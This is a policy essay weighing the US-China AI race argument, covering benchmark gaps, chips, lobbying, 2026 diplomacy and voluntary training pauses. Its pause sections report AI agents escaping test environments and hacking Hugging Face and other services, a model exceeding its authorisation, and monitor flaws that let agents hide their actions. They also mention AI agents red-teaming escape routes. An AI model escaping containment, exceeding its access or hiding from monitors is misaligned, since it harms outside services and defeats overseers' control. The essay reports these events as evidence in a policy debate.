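A defender of the race argument can accept all this and still say that China would win if America stopped. That depends on how close Chinese developers are to American ones, and on whether they have the chips to go further without an American leader to follow.

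### How far behind Chinese models are

The most detailed public comparison comes from the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026). CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, found that the model was the most capable Chinese one it had evaluated, and estimated that it was about eight months behind the American frontier.

CAISI compares models using a method like the one examiners use for students who have answered different questions. It assumes that each model has an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI estimated the abilities from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) and put them on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. If the DeepSeek model solves a task half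 the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time. CAISI counts the eight-month lag from OpenAI's release of GPT-5, which performed about as well as DeepSeek V4 Pro.

DeepSeek's own test results imply a lag of only about two months. The scores that CAISI measured help explain the difference.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 97% |
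| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Repairing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles that the public can't see (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language, also non-public (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32%, partly estimated |

The Chinese model scores almost as well as American models on well-known public tests but much worse on less familiar ones. Its developers may have chosen the tests on which it did well, or its training data may have included some of the public questions. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results. It works for a government that wants to be ahead, but it used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced one of the company's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

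Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, finds a shorter lag by comparing closed models with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed models on average since January. Its earlier estimate was three months. These figures measure China's lag only indirectly. Commentators often treat them as China's lag because the strongest open-weight models tend to be Chinese, but American companies release open-weight models too, and Alibaba keeps some of its models closed.

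Epoch AI's scores for individual models allow a more direct comparison. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. The margins of error are wide, though, and Kimi K2.6's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 148 to 159. The lag also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, on which open-weight models were about seven months behind.

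Moonshot AI released a stronger model, Kimi K3, in July. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, tested how well the model could attack computer systems. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it performed far worse than the leading American models but set a record for open-weight models. CAISI cautions that its estimate of the model's overall cyber ability is unusually uncertain because it comes from a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

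A business might hardly notice the same gap. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding and other tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. By contrast, it says, nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, although the model caused a sensation in January 2025.

The smallest figure in circulation for the gap between the best American and Chinese models is 2.7%. It comes from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as reported in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. This percentage can't be converted into months without knowing how fast scores rise, and it depends heavily on which tests are used. In CAISI's results, the two models were three percentage points apart in competition mathematics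 and 34 points apart on PortBench.

Most of these measures put China four to eight months behind the United States in the first half of 2026. They cover only released models, so they can't show how the best systems inside American and Chinese laboratories compare.

### Chips and electricity

Chinese developers have managed with far less computing power than American ones. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about 6 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. It estimates that GPT-5 took about eleven times as many and xAI's Grok 4 more than eighty times as many, though it labels both of these figures speculative. Kimi K2.5 scored slightly below GPT-5 and slightly above Grok 4, which were five or six months older.

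Followers can evidently reach a known level of ability cheaply. They may not be able to lead this way, because a developer at the frontier has to pay for experiments that fail. Computing power also limits how many customers a company can serve and how many AI systems it can set to work on research. If America stopped and China continued, Chinese progress might therefore slow too, which weakens the claim that China would take America's place. But a long American pause would give China time to obtain more chips.

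Klaassen and McDonald call semiconductors China's main constraint, though they think the American advantage is shrinking as Beijing spends billions on its own chip industry. China is much stronger in electricity, but spare electricity is of limited use for AI without enough advanced chips. In 2024 China generated more than 10,000 terawatt-hours, more than the United States, the European Union and India combined. It also added generating capacity equal to roughly a third of the American total, which is a lot to build in a year. Arbel and Tokson overstate this advantage when they write that China added more capacity that year than the entire American grid has.

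Officials in Washington and Beijing draw opposite conclusions about American export controls from DeepSeek's R1, which was trained on Nvidia H800s, chips designed to comply with those controls. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares how officials and internet users in the two countries discussed the model. American officials treated R1 as evidence that the controls leaked and needed tightening. Writers for Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, said the controls had failed and had only pushed Chinese firms to innovate. Engineers on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, were pleased with R1 but noted that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software.

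Liu and Widder argue that talk of a race helps create one, because governments use it to justify spending and restrictions, then cite the results as evidence that the race is real. Their account fits how the two governments reacted to R1, though a race that began with exaggerated talk could still become dangerous.

In November 2026 Donald Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and wouldn't mind selling it none, but he warned that if America didn't sell chips, "they'll make them themselves" (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). This is the inevitability argument applied to hardware, and it has the same gap. China may well make its own chips eventually, but if they came later or were worse, that would still affect how quickly it could build advanced AI.

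### How quickly leads disappear

OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, which worked through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. Researchers had long wondered whether this approach would produce new abilities. OpenAI said little about its methods, but Arbel and Tokson argue that the release gave away the most valuable secret, that the approach worked. Competitors then knew where to focus. DeepSeek released R1, its own reasoning model, four months later.

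Arbel and Tokson take this to show that racing ahead can help a rival advance. America's earlier lead had rested largely on chips, data and money. OpenAI's discovery shifted the contest towards algorithms, where Chinese researchers could compete more easily. A Chinese discovery could also help American laboratories, and Arbel and Tokson mention that Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had built R1.

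But R1 didn't put DeepSeek level with OpenAI, because OpenAI had already announced o3, the successor to o1, in December 2024. Since the release of o1, Chinese laboratories have mostly matched the leader's previous models within a few months without overtaking it. That won't do much to reassure someone who expects a short lead to be decisive.

American laboratories have copied one another too. In 2017, Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Companies that release open-weight models give away even more. DeepSeek, for example, built smaller versions of R1 on Meta's Llama models.

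Companies can also copy rivals' closed models through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this. According to Arbel and Tokson, Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation, and a count of exchanges doesn't show how much the copying helped. Arbel and Tokson also note that DeepSeek's V3 model often identified itself as ChatGPT. This could be a sign of distillation, but V3 might also have learned it from the large amount of ChatGPT-written text on the web.

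Distillation makes an American lead harder to keep, but Chinese companies that depend on it would find it harder to take the lead themselves, because they need a more advanced model to copy. If Chinese laboratories did move ahead and continued to publish their models' parameters, American companies could download them the same day. A Chinese lead would last much longer if the laboratories stopped publishing, which they might do once their models were valuable enough to keep secret.

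Arbel and Tokson admit that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on advanced chips. Catching up in those fields requires huge factories, a lot of capital and skills that engineers learn only by doing the work. AI knowledge spreads more easily, through papers, products that anyone can query and researchers who change employers.

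This distinction is convincing for algorithms, but AI also runs on the chips that lithography produces. A country that kept its rivals from getting such chips might hold a lead in computing power for years, even if every algorithm leaked. Arbel and Tokson think policymakers may be right to seek a lasting lead in chip design, lithography, data centres and power generation. But they oppose treating that lead as a reason to skip the cost-benefit analysis that governments apply to medicines, chemicals and cars.

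Arbel and Tokson argue that because AI has no finish line, a country could permanently win a military AI contest only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or frightening it into lasting submission. Politicians who say America must "win" seldom say they mean any of these. Arbel and Tokson also doubt that being first would bring lasting commercial dominance, because customers switch easily between models and the top-ranked companies change places every month.

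### If AI starts to improve itself

The best objection to the "no finish line" argument is that an intelligence explosion could turn a lead of a few months into a decisive strategic advantage.

Arbel and Tokson reply that the leader would need exponential growth to pull away, and they doubt it would achieve that. Technologies usually bring diminishing returns, and so far each equal step in AI performance has required multiplying the computing power used. Self-improving systems would also still need chips, factories and electricity. Without exponential growth, they expect rivals to catch up soon after the rivals' own systems began to improve themselves.

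The same lead in months gives the leader a larger advantage in ability if AI improves faster. The table shows how many times more capable the leader would be at any moment. It assumes that the ability of each country's AI doubles at a steady rate and that the follower always reaches a given level the same number of months after the leader.

| Ability doubles every | Follower 4 months behind | Follower 8 months behind |
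|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | 4 times |
| 1 month | 16 times | 256 times |

The numbers are invented, and AI ability has no single unit of measurement, but the example shows why people who agree that China is half a year behind can disagree completely about what the lead is worth. At the slow rate, the follower has a somewhat worse product, while at the fastest rate the same delay could leave it helpless.

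Arbel and Tokson are right that hardware would limit this kind of growth, but the limit wouldn't affect both countries equally. China could build power stations faster, while American laboratories could probably run many more automated researchers because they have more advanced chips. Export controls and security against theft would then protect an American lead, while cutting a few months of safety testing would add little to it, so the race argument would support guarding chips more than hurrying.

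### What people fear from a Chinese lead

Americans who warn about a Chinese lead often describe it in sweeping terms. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has warned that if America trailed China in AI, it would "fall behind everywhere", from the economy and the armed forces to science and education. OpenAI, as quoted by Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, warned that without the policies it wanted, "America loses, as does the success of democratic AI". Hegseth said that military AI would be a race in which "speed wins", and Vance spoke of enslavement. Arbel and Tokson collected most of these remarks.

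These harms would require leads of very different sizes. Chinese companies can gain customers and influence without leading at all, because many people will use a free model that is nearly as good. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, the White House's plan raises two worries of this kind, that Chinese models censor themselves on politics and that Chinese companies influence international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Both are reasonable, but a faster American race to superintelligence would do little about either. Cheaper American open-weight models and more diplomats at standards meetings would probably do more.

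Cyberattacks are a more immediate danger, and they don't require a Chinese lead either. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 helped with hacking tasks without refusing when the British and American institutes tested it. Anyone who can run a model like this can misuse it, including criminals with no connection to the Chinese government. Staying ahead might help American defenders find weaknesses before attackers do, which is one of the better reasons for wanting a lead. But pushing the frontier forward also gives followers more to copy.

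A lead of a few months might help China in a war fought during those months, but lasting control over the United States would take much more. China would have to overcome America's nuclear weapons, and Arbel and Tokson doubt that even radically advanced AI could disable a nuclear deterrent, because many of the systems involved are not connected to networks. They make this point about an American attempt to disarm China, but it also applies to a Chinese attempt to disarm the United States.

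The fear is strongest about superintelligence that obeys the Chinese leadership. The Communist Party already censors its citizens and watches them closely, and it faces no elections that could remove it. A system that far surpassed human ability could make that kind of rule permanent in China and perhaps extend it abroad. Nobody can rule this out by measuring current models. But for it to happen, China would have to come from behind, keep its system secret, control it and turn a lead into domination before anyone could respond. People who use this fear to justify racing should say how likely they think that combination is.

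### How Chinese commentators read a slowdown

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. Qi interviewed several Chinese experts for Global Times, and they thought Amodei wanted to hold China back. Ma Jihua, a telecoms industry commentator, said that American companies had become nervous as they watched Chinese models improve. "No company will actually slow down", he predicted, because each wants the others to slow down while it keeps going. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called talk of runaway AI a cover for companies whose enormous investments had not given them an overwhelming lead.

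Qi had some evidence for this reading. In the same appeal, Amodei asked Washington to tighten controls on chip exports to China and to crack down on distillation. A Chinese official could easily conclude that the slowdown was meant for China. Amodei would probably answer that America can slow down only if its lead is safe, but that is unlikely to reassure China, since he wants America to stay ahead of it.

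Global Times is a nationalist state newspaper, and it chose experts who agreed with one another, so the article shows that people are making this argument, not what the leadership privately thinks. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was milder. He criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called for countries to develop AI together for everyone's benefit.

Qi's experts and American hawks each expect the other country to keep developing AI and regard its talk of restraint as a trick. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that week that America could not have a moratorium without losing its edge to China. These expectations can lead two countries in a trust dilemma to race.

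### The talks of 2026

Both governments nevertheless spent much of 2026 talking about AI. China had been asking for international rules for some time. Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reports that Xi proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation in November 2025, which Chinese officials said could be based in Shanghai. The United States, it adds, rejected attempts to regulate AI through international bodies. The proposal would have suited China's ambitions, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Beijing refuses to discuss limits.

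Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) also reports that American chips licensed for sale to China were still not moving in September. According to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), officials from the two countries held an AI dialogue that month, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, even as Trump publicly rejected guardrails. At the White House, Xi urged that AI remain "under human control" and Trump resisted curbs, according to *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026).

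At the September summit, the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to continue a regular dialogue on AI, with the next round due by November. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), and the Chinese Foreign Ministry called them the China-US AI Dialogue.

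A hotline between the US and China could be useful. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagines AI agents breaking into sensitive American or Chinese systems on their own. Neither government would have a clear way to assure the other that it had not ordered an attack. But Stephen Wu, an investor, asks in the same article what would count as an incident and who would answer the call. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the plans for the dialogue included exchanges on testing models before release and a direct channel for serious incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he didn't say whether the channel was working yet.

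On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and Beijing objected. At the meeting, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump announced the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails". He said of superintelligence, "Problem is, it may be too super." KJZZ reported that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

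Trump's change of tone matters even without details, because he had long argued that regulation would help China win. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in America's lead gave him more freedom to approve such talks. This partly supports the claim that a country that feels safely ahead will be more willing to discuss safety. Chan still considered an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

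*Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), an article on a German investors' website, reports that Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, with AI regulation on the agenda. It also reports that China will require export licences for some robots from 29 December and may restrict selected AI products.

Neither government has yet announced a limit on what its own laboratories may build, or a way for the other to check one. The talks weaken the claim that China won't negotiate, but they don't show that it would accept inspections or keep a promise that went against its interests. America hasn't shown this either. A better test would be an offer that binds American companies as tightly as Chinese ones and doesn't depend on China accepting tighter chip controls. If Beijing refused that, the hawks would have much better evidence.

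## How companies and governments have acted on the two arguments

American companies cited the Chinese threat in arguments about American rules long before Washington and Beijing began to talk about AI. Their requests show how people use the race argument in practice. In 2026 several of their systems misbehaved, and the companies' responses tested the claim that competition leaves a developer no choice but to keep going.

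### The race argument in Washington

American officials began to fear losing an AI race in 2017, when China published its plan to lead the field by 2030, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The New Yorker later reported that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that year that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official eventually decided that this was a sales pitch. In 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of such a project.

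Mark Zuckerberg cited Chinese competition to argue against regulation in April 2018. He was testifying in the Senate because a consultancy, Cambridge Analytica, had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He told the senators that if America restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

Companies that sold AI to the armed forces had a financial interest in the argument about China. Scale AI received a $249 million deal from the Defense Department in 2022. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the company, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang ran a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Less than two months later, Wang co-wrote the proposal to deter a race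 to superintelligence by threatening sabotage.

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study relations with China, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It did not establish that China was already racing to build AGI. The commission is well respected in Washington, according to Hyperdimensional's *questions unasked and unanswered*, but Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* calls the evidence behind the recommendation "threadbare".

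People also use the race argument to support opposite policies. Biden's officials restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, partly because they thought the first country to reach AGI might dominate permanently. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for tighter restrictions for similar reasons. But Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world", and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to build its own. Transformer traces the disagreement to different ideas of victory. People who expect AGI soon want to keep chips from China, while people who think of AI as an export industry want to sell as many as possible.

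### When the speaker stands to gain

All these people had something to gain, but they could still be right. Chinese companies did become some of the largest sellers of facial recognition, which lends some support to Zuckerberg's argument, though it doesn't show that better privacy rules at home would have harmed American companies. Leopold Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly invested in energy, chips and data centres. He profits if people believe him, but he may also have made those investments because he believes what he wrote.

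Critics of the race have interests too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, which also funded research groups that influenced Biden's chip policy. Its article draws on a forthcoming paper that the article's author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, so the article isn't independent support for Ó hÉigeartaigh's view of China.

When people have a motive to make a claim, that is a reason to check it, and one way is to see whether they accept the parts of the argument that would cost them money. For example, a company that fears a Chinese lead should welcome strict rules against the theft of its models. OpenAI's comments to the White House on the *AI Action Plan* mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright restrictions on training data. When a company presents everything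 it wants as necessary for beating China, it's fair to suspect that it decided what it wanted first and added the justification later.

### Cutting rules to win

AI companies and their investors had the most to gain from the "we must beat China" argument when lawmakers proposed to regulate AI. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

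Industry groups then tried to stop all the states from regulating AI at once. The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, argued that a patchwork of state laws would give China a chance to pull ahead. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, after supporters failed to agree on a compromise. The following month Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund called Leading the Future, which raised over $100 million to support friendly candidates and oppose policies that might let China overtake America.

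In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the thinking behind such campaigns the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country becomes more secure by giving up safety rules that might slow its AI companies. He sets aside whether America and China are really racing and concludes that deregulation wouldn't deliver the security its supporters promise, because the resulting lead would be brief, rules don't slow developers much, and weaker rules would expose the country to new dangers.

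Abiri notes that the gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. China's lag in months is also short, though percentages are a poor guide to time.

Abiri's claim that rules do little to slow developers is harder to assess. Companies have reported that well-designed rules made their work easier, and a review of research found that environmental regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness. But a delay of a few months might matter more to an AI laboratory in a close race than it does to a carmaker. Abiri also says that environmental standards created Tesla and BYD, but this understates the role of subsidies.

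A single delay reduces a country's lead much less than a lasting slowdown does. If a safety test holds up one model by a month but doesn't delay later models, a country with a six-month lead loses one month of it. If rules make all development 10% slower, the country loses 1.2 months of progress every year, and a rival that keeps its pace catches up in five years. So a supporter of regulation should prefer rules that cause brief delays at dangerous moments to rules that add paperwork to all development.

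Abiri is most persuasive about security. Weaker rules would make it easier for criminals and foreign governments to use American models for propaganda and cyberattacks, and later perhaps for biological weapons. Deregulation removes a protection against American models, and the only protection it offers against Chinese ones is whatever advantage the extra speed brings. But Abiri goes too far when he says that deregulation guarantees the release of uncontrollable AGI. Some rules slow developers without making anyone safer, and dropping those would be sensible regardless of competition with China.

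### A dropped pledge and a summer of pauses

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules it wrote for itself, Anthropic promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped this commitment in February 2026. Semafor reported that month that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This turns the inevitability argument into company policy. If rivals would carry on regardless, Anthropic might lose its place at the frontier by pausing, without making anyone safer. But the change also excuses Anthropic from pausing when the race is close, which is when *Racing to the Precipice* predicts that developers will take the most risks.

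Events soon showed that companies were freer to stop than the new policy implied. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI responded by pausing some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

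Anthropic's models had also broken into real organisations during tests, and the company announced its own pause in a post on 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long | What rivals released around then |
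|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | xAI's Grok 4.6 (12 August) |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | A test version of DeepSeek's V4 Flash (21 August) |
| Anthropic, August | Outside tests of hacking ability, and riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training | Grok 4.6 and the DeepSeek model |
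| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September); Google announced Gemini 4 Argon (30 September) |

On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

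These decisions refute the strongest version of the claim that competition leaves companies no choice. Two companies in a close race stopped some of their most important work without being legally required to, and neither collapsed. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The Irish Times reports that the company also delayed selling shares to the public until 2027, after Altman cited safety concerns.

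But the pauses were short, and OpenAI had selfish reasons for them. A company whose agents hack other businesses risks lawsuits, angry customers and new laws, so it would want to fix the problem even if it cared only about profit. The pauses therefore don't show that a company would stop for a year, or give up a profitable system to avoid a danger that would fall mainly on other people. They are also weak evidence about companies further behind, because OpenAI and Anthropic were ahead of most of their rivals, and a company in the lead can more easily absorb a two-week delay.

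There is also no good evidence that the field slowed down. The rivals' releases show that OpenAI's customers had alternatives, but they don't prove that the field kept its pace, because a model released two days into OpenAI's September pause must have been nearly finished before the pause began.

### Amodei's call to slow down

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, publicly warned about where the industry was heading. Four days later Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Its title contains the phrase "Pacing the Frontier", which was already the name of an open letter from AI company employees that the essay links to.

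Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says he changed his mind because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of badly behaved agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over much of the internet. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He argues that in 2026, by contrast, an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

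His plan has three parts. Each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with nearly the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to letting in outside evaluators.

In a CBS interview that month, Amodei said the hardest dilemma was that China or another country might refuse to slow down while Western companies did, according to Infobae's *CEO de Anthropic culpó a China de ser el “dilema más difícil”* (2026). AI's military advantages made refusal tempting. In his essay, he therefore limits any slowdown by democracies to the size of the lead that American companies hold over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, according to Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026).

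Like Aschenbrenner, Amodei sees a lead over China as time to work on safety. Stefan Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he objects that Amodei never says what China would lead in, or how a better model would lead to military domination when drones also need factories, minerals and trained crews. He also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by worrying that AI will escape human control when he writes about safety, but assuming that it will obey the Chinese government when he writes about China. Amodei does say that Chinese projects might lose control of their systems, so the contradiction is less complete than Bauschard suggests, though the more likely a system is to escape, the less it matters which country built it.

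Leaders of other laboratories welcomed the essay. Altman said he agreed and promised that OpenAI would accept the same kind of evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was also supportive. These statements did not bind anyone to a slower pace, and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

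Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race to the bottom makes AI more dangerous and doesn't argue against slowing it, but he doesn't want Amodei to be the one who does so. When he wrote the essay, Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares by telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market. Karpf thinks the industry shouldn't police itself and that regulation should change what companies find profitable.

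### How politicians answered

Trump rejected the idea. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. He also agreed with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, that there should be no slowdown, in a phone call that Huang let a conference audience hear. Mike Johnson, who had said that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China, sent the House home a day early ahead of the midterm elections. Attorney General Todd Blanche dismissed the Democrats' alarm as an attempt to influence the vote.

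Earlier in the year, Scott Bessent had written in a post that Transformer quotes that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any country except the United States set the global standard. In his essay, Amodei says he agrees with Bessent about the danger of a Chinese lead, but he drew a different conclusion from it and wanted to use part of America's lead to slow down.

According to The Irish Times, Vance told the companies that if they believed they had built a modern Frankenstein, they should stop. A year earlier, he had wondered whether an American pause might leave Americans enslaved to Chinese AI. Now he treated stopping as a decision each company could make.

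Amodei had written that some kinds of coordination between companies would be legally difficult and would need the government's support. For example, competitors who agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law. So the companies were waiting for the government to make joint restraint possible, while the vice president was telling them to restrain themselves, and each side could truthfully say that the other had not acted. But the government had the power to end this stand-off by passing a law, while no single company could end it.

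The administration did shift its position slightly. At the end of September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. Days earlier, the government had agreed with China on an incident channel.

### From October to December

OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October after an 11-day pause, but didn't announce this until 23 October. During the pause, it tightened security, cut off internet access, and had teams of AI agents look for ways out. They found several, including a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding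 from its monitors.

The research groups METR and Redwood Research had meanwhile found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it was using. METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause evidently produced useful work, but OpenAI wanted to resume training and also decided when it was safe to do so.

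Competition continued through the autumn. In September, a Google manager said the company was seeing early signs of AI improving itself. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, two months after its chief executive asked the industry to slow down.

Then on 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks and the longest so far. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to safety projects. Anthropic also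 held back the general release of some advanced models. Smaller research projects continued, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, and existing products stayed on sale.

This delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint than the summer's pauses, because Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident had caused it. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If America's lead is six months and Chinese developers don't slow down too, a six-week delay uses up nearly a quarter of it. Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public, and their price rose about 8% in early trading after the news, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it gives little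 reason to think that investors punish every delay.

Anthropic also began to wait 14 days before using a new, more capable model to help develop its successors. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. The difference between the two waiting periods is a fair measure of how much restraint Anthropic thinks it can exercise alone. If such a rule delayed every generation by 90 days, two generations would use up a six-month lead, though the real delay would probably be shorter because people could keep working on the next model without the newest one's help. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents the company's measures as experiments that it may change.

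Amodei (2026) also claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic's example improves its competitors. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic on evaluators is a public example of this influence and supports the argument that a careful laboratory can make its rivals safer. But the blogger thezvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has given its evaluators everything it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

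Some critics thought Amodei's proposed law would do too much. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, said Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he also predicted that today's leading companies would write the rules and use them to keep others out. Amodei's exemption for smaller companies partly answers this objection, but a newcomer would face the full cost of complying as soon as it became a serious competitor.

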